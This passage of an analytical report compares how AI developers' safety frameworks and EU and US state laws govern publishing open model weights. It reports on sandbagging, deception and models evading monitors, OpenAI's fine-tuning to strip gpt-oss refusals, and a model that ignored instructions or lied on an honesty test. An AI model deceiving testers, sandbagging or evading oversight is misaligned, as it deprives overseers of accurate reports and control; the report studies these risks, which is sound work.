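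The firmest limit on publishing weights is in Anthropic's plan for chemical and biological weapons risks. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve protections that include classifiers that screen user requests, access controls, and security for the weights. Publishing the weights of a model that needs these protections would break that promise. Anthropic's plan for misaligned systems doesn't rule out publication, because Anthropic could publish a model's weights and still describe the model in its reports.

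Some of Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors. It will delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument of the kind it recommends to the industry, a standard that publishing the weights could not meet. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, which would also be very hard with open weights. Neither promise applies to a model that has crossed only the threshold for misaligned systems.

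Risk Reports are the other possible check. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. It must keep its practices consistent with the safeguards it has described or report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. That comes close to a general rule against publishing a dangerous model's weights. But if Anthropic published the weights anyway, it might not explain the change until months later, when it could not take them back.

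The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the case for going ahead is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that oversees the company, must both approve the Risk Report if Anthropic finds that AI poses a high risk across the industry and relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to that risk. This rule could well cover a decision to publish weights because similar ones were already available. It is a large change from 2023, when Anthropic refused to count other companies' language models at all.

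### Readings of the third version

Williams and Freund initially disliked version 3.0, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They think this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have drawn attention and shown that the company took the danger seriously, while a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and justifies deployment anyway will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without copying the new reports.

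Williams and Freund came to view the policy more favourably after studying it. An escape clause in a footnote to the old commitment let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent ones. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. Keeping the commitment and using the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of what the company will do, and they value the Risk Reports because the reports also cover internal models.

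Their main remaining complaint is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest it could at least have promised to get the board's approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. Since then, Anthropic has allowed the Trust to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, but it has also slightly loosened its requirement to share the report internally. Since July, it has had to share the fully unredacted version with only 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could see it.

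For open weights, losing the requirement to write an affirmative case probably matters more than losing the requirement to pause. Anthropic could have avoided a pause by improving its safeguards, but it would still have had to write the affirmative case. A Risk Report may contain the same analysis. Anthropic expects to be able to argue that its models will not carry out catastrophic sabotage, but it no longer guarantees that it can.

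A harsher criticism concerns the strategy behind the policy, by which Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top" where competitors copy its safety practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi considers Anthropic's safety standard woefully inadequate and argues that by racing to build the most capable models, the company also pushes others to race.

### What held models back in 2026

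Anthropic's tightest restriction on access in 2026 was about cybersecurity, not autonomy. It gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before models with similar hacking skills became common. In a June essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described Mythos Preview as proof that frontier models pose very real cybersecurity risks. He thought serious risks from AI autonomy might follow soon.

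None of the four thresholds covers hacking. Version 2.2 of the policy listed cyber operations as an ability to keep assessing, and Anthropic said it would consider tiered access or phased deployment for models that were good at them. Anthropic removed that passage in version 3.0, then restricted Mythos Preview in that way a few weeks later. This shows that Anthropic will hold back a model even when no threshold requires it, so outsiders cannot work out from the policy which models it would refuse to publish.

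Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June.

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says that the delay is meant to improve security and alignment and that no specific incident or concern prompted it. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Version 3.4 of the company's policy required a delay only if Anthropic believed that it had a clear lead and a model at the automated-research threshold, or that its safeguards fell short of those of equally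 advanced competitors. Since April, however, the policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause in other circumstances.

Anthropic is also holding back the general release of some newer models. According to Tech Trenches, it is waiting for better classifiers to detect misuse, so the decision is again not based on a finding about misalignment. The concern about misuse would count even more strongly against publishing those models' weights.

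Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying training of a new base model by more than a month to better protect its weights against theft. A company that delays training for this reason is very unlikely to give the weights away. But the newsletter objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when the security work is good enough.

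Research automation may be the first of the thresholds on autonomy and misalignment to have a visible effect. WSOC-TV reports that METR, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. The doubling in version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework is a different measure, because it covers AI capabilities as a whole and compares progress with what would happen without significant help from AI. Such help may already have been present a year earlier.

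Amodei now wants the law to impose the kind of rule that Anthropic gave up in February. His proposals include "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to WSOC-TV. Such a law would remove Anthropic's main objection to binding itself, which is that its competitors might not do the same.

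## What OpenAI and Google tested before publishing weights

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, and Google DeepMind published those of Gemma 4 in April 2026. Both companies had safety frameworks in force at the time. OpenAI made an unusual effort to find out how dangerous other people could make its model in biology and cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's published safety results for Gemma 4 cover only harmful content, such as hate speech. Neither company reported testing its model for long-range autonomy, sandbagging or deceptive alignment.

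### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the safety tests for two open-weight models. The larger has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single high-end graphics processor, while the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI tested the larger model in the form it planned to release and found it below the High threshold in all three Tracked Categories. It then asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach High, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

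*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to answer these questions. OpenAI imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. It simulated this attacker using its most effective reinforcement learning methods.

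OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, while its general abilities stayed about the same. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. The biology version was trained on specialist questions and on using web search. It was also trained to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, where early experiments had shown the widest gap between the model and human experts. The hacking version was trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles that players solve by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system.

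Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune a version for AI self-improvement. They thought the model was not close to the High threshold in that category and that a little more training was unlikely to improve its agentic abilities much.

### What the fine-tuned versions could do

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that rarely refuses. The table combines their results with those in the model card.

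| Test | Human experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Obscure practical knowledge in biology | 63% (80th percentile) | Above the experts, about level with o3 |
| Mistakes in published lab procedures | 42% (median) | Below the experts and o3 |
| Mistakes in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts and o3 |
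| Professional-level hacking challenges | Not measured | Three points below o3 |
| Attacks on a simulated network | Not measured | 0% without hints, the same as o3 |

To reach High in biology, a model must give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned model had extensive knowledge but was worse than experts at diagnosing failed experiments, which novices would presumably need help with.

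Wallace and colleagues also compared the biology version of gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It was generally the most capable of the four, though usually by a small margin. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about three to five points higher than the DeepSeek model with web browsing. OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. If anything, the comparison overstated the risk that gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the other models and so underestimated what attackers could do with them.

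OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it can do little about an open-weight model after release. That reasoning is a little odd, since irreversibility seems like a better reason to worry about how dangerous a model is in absolute terms. Wallace and colleagues, like Tse and colleagues, do warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. OpenAI did not need its framework's exception for marginal risk, because it had found that the model was below the High threshold.

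Fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking. Most of the failures that Wallace and colleagues saw came from general agentic weaknesses, such as poor time management, trouble using tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. Although the tests were not designed to measure autonomy, the results are also the release's best evidence about it, because a model that loses track of time during a hacking challenge is unlikely to run a long operation by itself.

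### The advisory group and the outside reviewers

The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, even after this fine-tuning. The published documents do not include the group's reasoning.

OpenAI also asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. The reviewers read a draft of the paper and questioned its authors for an hour. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. For example, it added the test on unpublished lab procedures, which the model could not have seen online.

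METR (2025) describes its review as intentionally narrow. OpenAI wanted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, either for drawing out dangerous capabilities or for additional tests relevant to catastrophic risk. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its account of the review. At OpenAI's request, it removed one reference to an unpublished draft, but says this did not change its conclusions.

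METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them. This matters because o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, so the one where it fell short, about published lab procedures, may have determined whether a model counted as High. The models' low scores on the unpublished procedures make OpenAI's finding more convincing, but outsiders cannot tell how close gpt-oss came to the threshold.

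The assumptions about the attacker also exclude some plausible cases. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had postponed the release in July 2025. He wrote on X that the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and that nobody can take weights back once they are published. OpenAI does not mention the delay in the model card or the paper, so it is unclear which tests the delay made possible.

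### What OpenAI measured about misalignment

OpenAI tested the gpt-oss models for AI self-improvement by having them fix real software problems, reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's staff, and replicate published AI research. The closed models o3 and o4-mini did best on all three tests, though the gpt-oss models came within two points of o4-mini at reproducing code changes. Wallace and colleagues considered every existing frontier model to be well below the High threshold for self-improvement, so gpt-oss probably had a comfortable margin. But OpenAI did not fine-tune the models for these tasks before testing them.

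OpenAI also tested whether the models put a developer's instructions above a user's. In one test, a user tried to make the model say "access granted" when its standing instructions forbade it. The larger gpt-oss model resisted 78% of the time, compared with 92% for o4-mini, and was also worse at keeping its standing instructions secret. These results are the closest in the card to evidence of instruction alignment, one of the five claims that OpenAI's framework allows about a misaligned model. OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to explain the weakness and that developers could fine-tune the models to be more robust.

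OpenAI was stricter a year later, when it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra because the model frequently ignored instructions, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. The cases differ because Astra was far more capable and could do much more damage if it disobeyed. Still, OpenAI could have monitored Astra after release and withdrawn it, which was not possible with the model whose weights it had published.

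As a precaution against misalignment, OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the content of gpt-oss's chain of thought. Its researchers had found that a model punished for "bad thoughts" there could learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. OpenAI wanted people who download the model to have a better chance of catching bad behaviour by reading its reasoning. Later fine-tuning could remove this advantage, but it comes with the weights, whereas OpenAI's own monitors do not.

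OpenAI did not report how faithfully the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. In the card's section on "hallucinated chains of thought", OpenAI gives no measurements and only warns that the reasoning may include false or unsafe material, which developers should filter before showing it to users. OpenAI did measure hallucinations in the models' answers. Without web access, the larger model gave wrong answers to 78% of one set of factual questions and 49% of another set about people. These rates are high, but a model can be wrong without trying to mislead anyone.

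The card contains no assessment of Long-range Autonomy, Sandbagging, Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, or Undermining Safeguards, the Research Categories that OpenAI had created four months earlier. None of the outside recommendations that OpenAI or METR describes covers them either. The framework did not require a response to long-range autonomy or undermining safeguards for a model below High, so omitting those tests was at least consistent with the rules.

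The omission of sandbagging is harder to defend, because OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss was below High depended on the model performing as well as it could. The fine-tuning offers some reassurance, since a long training run that rewards correct answers would probably make sandbagging hard to sustain. Nothing in the results suggests that gpt-oss deliberately underperformed. But OpenAI did not fine-tune the model for self-improvement, so this reassurance covers only biology and hacking.

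### OpenAI's later open-weight models

In October 2025 OpenAI published two more models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which it made by training the gpt-oss models further. They label messages according to a written content policy that a developer provides. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that the models are based on an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding consistent judgements.

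OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) compares the new models' safety with that of the original gpt-oss. OpenAI's summary of the report does not mention autonomy, sandbagging or scheming. Training a model to sort messages is unlikely to make it much better at biology or hacking, so OpenAI could reasonably rely on its August tests for those risks, but it had no earlier results on sandbagging or deception.

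### What Google DeepMind reported about Gemma 4

Google DeepMind built Gemma 4 from the same research and technology as its closed model Gemini 3, according to Verdict's *Google unveils Gemma 4 open AI models for diverse hardware use*. The models range from 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters, and the smallest can run on a phone. A 12-billion-parameter version followed on June 3, 2026 (Lacombe and Martins, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*).

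Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says the models undergo the "same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". Taken literally, that would include the tests of stealth and situational awareness that Google DeepMind ran on Gemini 3 Pro. But the report gives safety results only for policies on child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. The model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, lists the same policies. The company found few violations and a clear improvement on Gemma 3.

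The Gemma Team ran these tests without safety filters, which is the right choice for an open-weight model. However, the results show only how the original weights behave, since the team reported no tests on copies retrained to be harmful.

The report mentions the Frontier Safety Framework in one sentence, where the team says its testing upholds the framework's commitments. The report gives no result for any Critical Capability Level or Tracked Capability Level. It cites the framework's 2024 version, which was replaced long ago. That version still covered autonomy, but the report includes no safety test of autonomy either. The citation is probably just out of date.

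The rules that applied to each Gemma 4 model depended on its release date. When Google DeepMind published the first models in early April, version 3.0 of its framework was in force, and that version's instrumental-reasoning levels could not have held back a release. Google added the stealth threshold on April 17, so it could have applied to the 12-billion-parameter model released in June, if that model was close enough to Google's frontier for the framework to cover it.

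The Gemma 4 technical report and model card don't include threshold results. Google DeepMind could have argued that none of the models was close enough to a threshold, but neither document gives that reason. The Gemma Team instead advertises "frontier-level performance" on difficult reasoning tasks.

The evidence on how far Gemma lags behind is mixed. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the largest model of the previous generation scored 42% on graduate-level science questions, while Google DeepMind's closed Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 65%. The benchmark tables in the Gemma 4 report compare it only with Gemma 3, but the report also gives scores from Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. In June 2026 the largest Gemma 4 model ranked 43rd with a score of 1451, and the leader, Claude Fable 5, had 1508. With that gap, voters would prefer the leader's answer about 58%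 of the time. However, Arena mostly measures which answers people like and gives little evidence of whether a model could evade oversight.

Gemma's agentic abilities have improved much more clearly. The largest Gemma 4 model solved 36% of a hard set of command-line tasks, compared with 4% for the largest Gemma 3 model. On simulated customer service for a shop, the score rose from about 7% to 86%. Gains this large in one generation are a good reason to test for dangerous autonomy, though neither result shows it.

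The Gemma Team promises to share models only when it is confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh foreseeable risks". This promise resembles the framework's exception for open release, though the word "significantly" makes it sound stricter. The team does not explain in the report how it weighed the benefits against the risks. It also says it remains committed to monitoring how people use the models, but it cannot monitor downloaded copies.

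*Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reports that Gemma models had passed one billion downloads by August 2026. Google DeepMind also keeps building on the weights itself. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) describes a December release based on Gemma 4, a useful scientific tool that predicts how cells react to drugs. The release shows that people could get abilities from Gemma 4 beyond those Google DeepMind measured in April.

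### Low capability and the decision to publish

OpenAI's tests of biology, hacking and self-improvement could each have stopped the release of gpt-oss. If the Safety Advisory Group had rated the model High in any of these areas, OpenAI would have had to keep the weights secure, which it could not do if it published them.

A finding that gpt-oss deceived people would not have had the same effect, because OpenAI's response to models that undermine safeguards does not apply to a model below the High capability threshold. OpenAI's leaders could still have cancelled the release, but no rule would have required them to.

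OpenAI therefore based its decision to publish gpt-oss on the model's low capability, and Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to that decision. This was sensible because the model failed every unaided attack on a simulated network, so it could not do much harm alone even if its tendencies were bad. Low capability is probably also why Google DeepMind was comfortable publishing Gemma 4, but the company has not said so.

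OpenAI may not be able to use this justification for much longer. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. By July 2026 OpenAI was treating all three of its GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). None reached High in self-improvement. If OpenAI wanted to publish the weights of a model like Luna, it would have to deal with the security rule that did not apply to gpt-oss. It would also have to respond to any evidence of long-range autonomy or undermining safeguards, because the model would meet the condition that gpt-oss did not.

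## Other developers' frameworks and the law on open weights

Among developers that publish the weights of large models, Meta has the rules most likely to stop a release because of misalignment. In April 2026 it set thresholds for loss of control, and before an open-weight release it has to test its safeguards against people who can retrain the model. xAI promises to release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, but its latest framework contains no measurable limit. Several Chinese companies publish strong models, but none of these companies is in METR's 2025 list of safety frameworks. Developers can face penalties under European and Californian law, though mostly for breaking limits they set themselves.

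### Meta's two frameworks

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. For a model at the high-risk threshold, Meta wrote "Do not release". It said it would stop developing a model at the critical threshold if it could not mitigate the risk. Few developers have written a clearer rule against publishing weights. But the framework had no threshold for misalignment, so a model could have deceived its testers without reaching any threshold.

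Meta added loss of control as a risk domain in April 2026, in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. In the same update, it replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" and "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations". Meta has therefore never had a misalignment threshold and a flat instruction not to release at the same time.

The change is smaller than it sounds. Meta still cannot deploy a high-risk model until safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. A model also reaches the high threshold more easily than before, because it only has to "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario rather than "uniquely enable" one.

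Meta defines loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could have significant real-world effects, with no feasible way to regain it. Its tests have two stages and check whether a model threatens pre-deployment testing or post-deployment monitoring, both of which control depends on. Meta doesn't try to list the disasters that might follow a loss of control.

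| What could go wrong | Simple test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress outruns safety testing | Reliably finish software tasks that take a professional two hours or more | Do the work of a senior research engineer, or substantially accelerate AI progress |
| Behaviour in tests fails to predict behaviour in use | Score differently on important tests when the experiment encourages it | Recognise tests and adapt to them without monitors noticing |
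| The model disables or evades its monitors | Carry out a competing side task while still doing the main task well | Identify the monitors and get past them undetected |

Meta rates a model that passes none of the simple tests as moderate or lower. If the model passes one, Meta runs the harder tests. If those results suggest a substantial contribution to a scenario, staff use safety cases and further analysis to decide between high and critical. In the evasion tests, Meta also counts a model as able to evade detection if Meta cannot rule this out with reasonable confidence.

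In the second row, Meta sets a sandbagging threshold with consequences, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have not done. If Meta found that a model was hiding its abilities from testers well enough to meet the threshold, it would have to reduce the risk before releasing the model, even if the model had no knowledge of weapons.

### How Meta's thresholds apply to published weights

Meta counts open release, which it defines as releasing weights externally for research or development, as a form of deployment. When considering such a release, it trains the model further in the relevant areas to estimate the greatest capability outsiders could get from it. Meta's safeguards must also withstand attackers who can change the model's behaviour by training it further. If Meta decides to publish the weights of a previously closed model, it treats the change as a reason to update its published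 risk report. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are less clear about whether such a change would lead to a new assessment.

Meta's planned safeguards against loss of control are better detection of bad behaviour, safety cases, research on keeping models easy to monitor, and tracking how much AI speeds up AI research. None of these would restrain a copy of a model on someone else's computer. To publish the weights of a model it had rated high for loss of control, Meta would have to show that alignment training alone had reduced the risk to moderate, and that this reduction would survive retraining. On a strict reading, a high rating would therefore block publication.

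Against that reading, Meta's staff could argue that publishing the weights adds little danger, because Meta says loss of control may be about equally likely with any type of deployment, including internal use. But the test under the rule is whether the safeguards are good enough for the planned release. If they are not, Meta has little reason to publish the model just because it would also be dangerous in internal use.

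The security rule supports the same conclusion. Models rated high require tighter control over access to their weights, and Meta assigns the rating before it considers safeguards. For models rated moderate or lower, Meta says that security depends on how it plans to deploy them, but it doesn't say this for higher ratings.

Meta's numerical limits on a model's tendencies are much less demanding. Once a model passes certain simple tests, Meta's examples of acceptable results include at least 40% on MASK and at most 50% on the Agent Misalignment benchmark. LLM Stats' *MASK* describes the first benchmark as a set of 1,000 questions that measures whether models report their beliefs faithfully when someone pressures them to lie. Meta calls these thresholds illustrative and considers the results alongside other evidence.

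### The release of Muse Spark Open

Meta published the weights of a large agentic model on October 15, 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes the model as built for coding and long tasks, with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. It runs on two high-end desktop computers, so someone could leave it working unsupervised at home.

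Meta gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public. Meta says the model met the release thresholds in its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". It had not used that name in April, so it may not have applied exactly the April rules. Meta released a model card with detailed results alongside the weights, but had not yet published the full evaluation report. That delay matters more than it would for a closed model, because people could already have downloaded the weights by the time anyone found a serious problem in the report.

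Earlier reports on the same model family suggest that misuse was a harder problem than loss of control. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the first model's remaining risks acceptable for use within the company's own assistant, Meta AI. For a later version, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) rated the risk of loss of control moderate or lower even without safeguards. It could not rule out that the model reached the high threshold in cybersecurity or in chemistry and biology, and Meta relied on several layers of safeguards to release it.

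If Muse Spark Open has similar abilities, Meta needed safety training that survives fine-tuning by others, which the tampering experiments found missing in smaller models. Meta would also have had to explain how tighter control over the weights was compatible with offering them on Hugging Face. The announcement mentions strong safeguards but addresses neither point.

Meta's more advanced Muse Wonder remains closed. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, said it generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Misalignment thresholds do not seem to be the reason. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta rated Wonder's remaining risk as moderate or lower in all three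 domains, including loss of control. The threshold that Meta could not rule out Wonder reaching without safeguards was for chemical and biological misuse.

In April, Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk decided whether to deploy a model. According to Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced in August that the board would decide whether new models meet safety criteria it has approved. He wrote that it was in nobody's interest for him or anyone else to be solely responsible for how superintelligence develops. The board could then refuse to publish a deceptive model if its criteria cover deception.

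### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI, which develops the Grok models, once had the most exact misalignment threshold of any developer. xAI (2025) covered malicious use and loss of control in a Risk Management Framework dated August 20, 2025, and days later it published the weights of Grok 2.5, an older model. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the limit: xAI would deploy a system only if its dishonesty rate on MASK was "less than 1 out of 2".

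xAI's limit was stricter than Meta's if Meta's percentage counts the questions on which a model does not lie. Even so, a model that lied just under half the time would have met xAI's limit. Another objection in the post is that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. This is mostly right, because a model with hidden aims could easily answer MASK's questions honestly. The test still has some use, because if a model lies readily under pressure, its statements about its own intentions are hard to trust.

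xAI broke this limit a week after publishing the framework, when it announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI did not directly acknowledge breaking its rule. It argued that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, and that the MASK result was not a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant.

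The first argument resembles OpenAI's case for gpt-oss and could also support publishing weights. The second could not, because a developer can't control what people do with a downloaded model. Grok Code Fast 1 is also an agent that writes and runs code, which makes loss of control a more natural concern than it is in a chat about history.

xAI has since moved away from numbers. xAI (2025) revised its framework in December to include catastrophic risk as California defines it, and described the framework's thresholds as ones it "may utilize". The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30 contains no numerical limit on dishonesty. Loss of control is one of its four main risks, and xAI says it measures models' propensity for deception and sycophancy, but it does not say what result would be too high. It calls exact loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely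 specify".

xAI has replaced the old limit with a promise to develop or release a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. It refers to risk tiers without describing them. The framework does not mention open weights, though xAI says its safeguards take account of how it releases and distributes a model.

xAI may also revoke users' access or temporarily shut down a system during an emergency, but both would be hard to do once the weights were published. It tries to stop outsiders from collecting large amounts of Grok's written reasoning to copy its abilities, because it says this spreads advanced AI without authorisation. Publishing the weights would give outsiders far more than that reasoning does. xAI could reply that a release it chooses is authorised, and OpenAI could make the same argument about its rules on theft.

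### Chinese developers

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have released advanced open models. METR's 2025 comparison of safety frameworks included no Chinese developers, though some Chinese companies may have published frameworks since. A company without a framework may still test for deception or hold back a model, but it has made no public promise that anyone could check.

Z.AI is a partial exception. Under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Z.AI and Concordia AI in 2026 leaves out loss of control, so a finding about biological weapons might block publication under it, but a finding of deception would not.

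Concordia AI had taken a different view earlier. In July 2025, it and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that publishes the weights of its Intern models, released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers in general. The framework covers loss of control and sorts models into three zones. Developers can deploy green-zone models routinely. Yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and developers should suspend development, deployment or both for red-zone models.

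The yellow zone would probably be enough to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, since the developer cannot control the deployment of a model that anyone can download. That would make the Shanghai framework stricter than OpenAI's on autonomy and deception. But it is a voluntary guide, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have not promised to follow it.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce serious risks and to protect the models against theft. By default, this class includes any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

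The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. Constantin (2026) observes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption therefore applies only to models below the frontier. Muse Spark Open might not qualify anyway, because its licence restricts some commercial use.

Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess. The Code defines it much as OpenAI does, and names misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible causes. Signatories must also try to keep models from sandbagging their tests.

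The Code then requires a signatory to decide whether each risk is acceptable, which most safety frameworks leave vague. For each risk, the signatory sets tiers in advance and adds a safety margin, and it may put a model on the market only if it finds the risks acceptable. Under the Act, a free download counts as putting a model on the market, so a signatory has to find the risk of losing control acceptable before it publishes the weights. Its safeguards must also suit the way it distributes the model and be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning.

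This is a real condition, but the developer writes the tiers and judges the result. The Code sets no maximum acceptable rate of deception. xAI signed the Code's safety and security chapter and copied much of this procedure into its June framework, but it gave no figure either.

The Code settles whether security requirements forbid publishing a model's weights, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves open. Signatories must protect the weights until they make them publicly available for download or securely delete them. Because this duty ends at publication, it does not forbid publication. A model is also exempt if it is less capable than any model whose weights are publicly available for download. Each strong open-weight release may therefore reduce the security that the Code requires for weaker closed models. Under these rules, only the decision about whether a model's risk is acceptable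 can stop a developer from publishing its weights.

Meta refused to sign the Code, and TechCentral.ie notes that its executive Joel Kaplan had criticised the EU's approach as flawed. Meta must still obey the Act, but it can show in another way that it has dealt with the risks. Mistral, a French developer that did sign, recently released its trillion-parameter Large 4 to compete with Chinese open-weight models, so the Code already applies to a company whose business centres on open weights.

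### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has been in force since January 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

The Act covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several kinds of behaviour, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or the model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The words "or user" matter for open weights because a developer has no control over a downloaded copy, but the copy could still evade the control of the person running it.

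Under the Act, deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment. Before deploying, a developer must review its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards, but the Act does not say which results should prevent deployment. The required security practices cover only "unreleased model weights", so here too the duty to secure weights is not a reason to keep them closed. OpenAI uses the same phrase in the governance framework it wrote to meet these laws.

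Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. A downloaded copy that deceives whoever runs it apparently does not count either, because the clause refers to the developer's controls. The state could therefore hear about deception by a model inside Meta but not about the same behaviour in a published Meta model, unless someone got hurt.

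New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian law and takes effect in January 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations. The legislature's original bill would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given the state its own standard for blocking an open-weight release. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition.

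### What a regulator could do now

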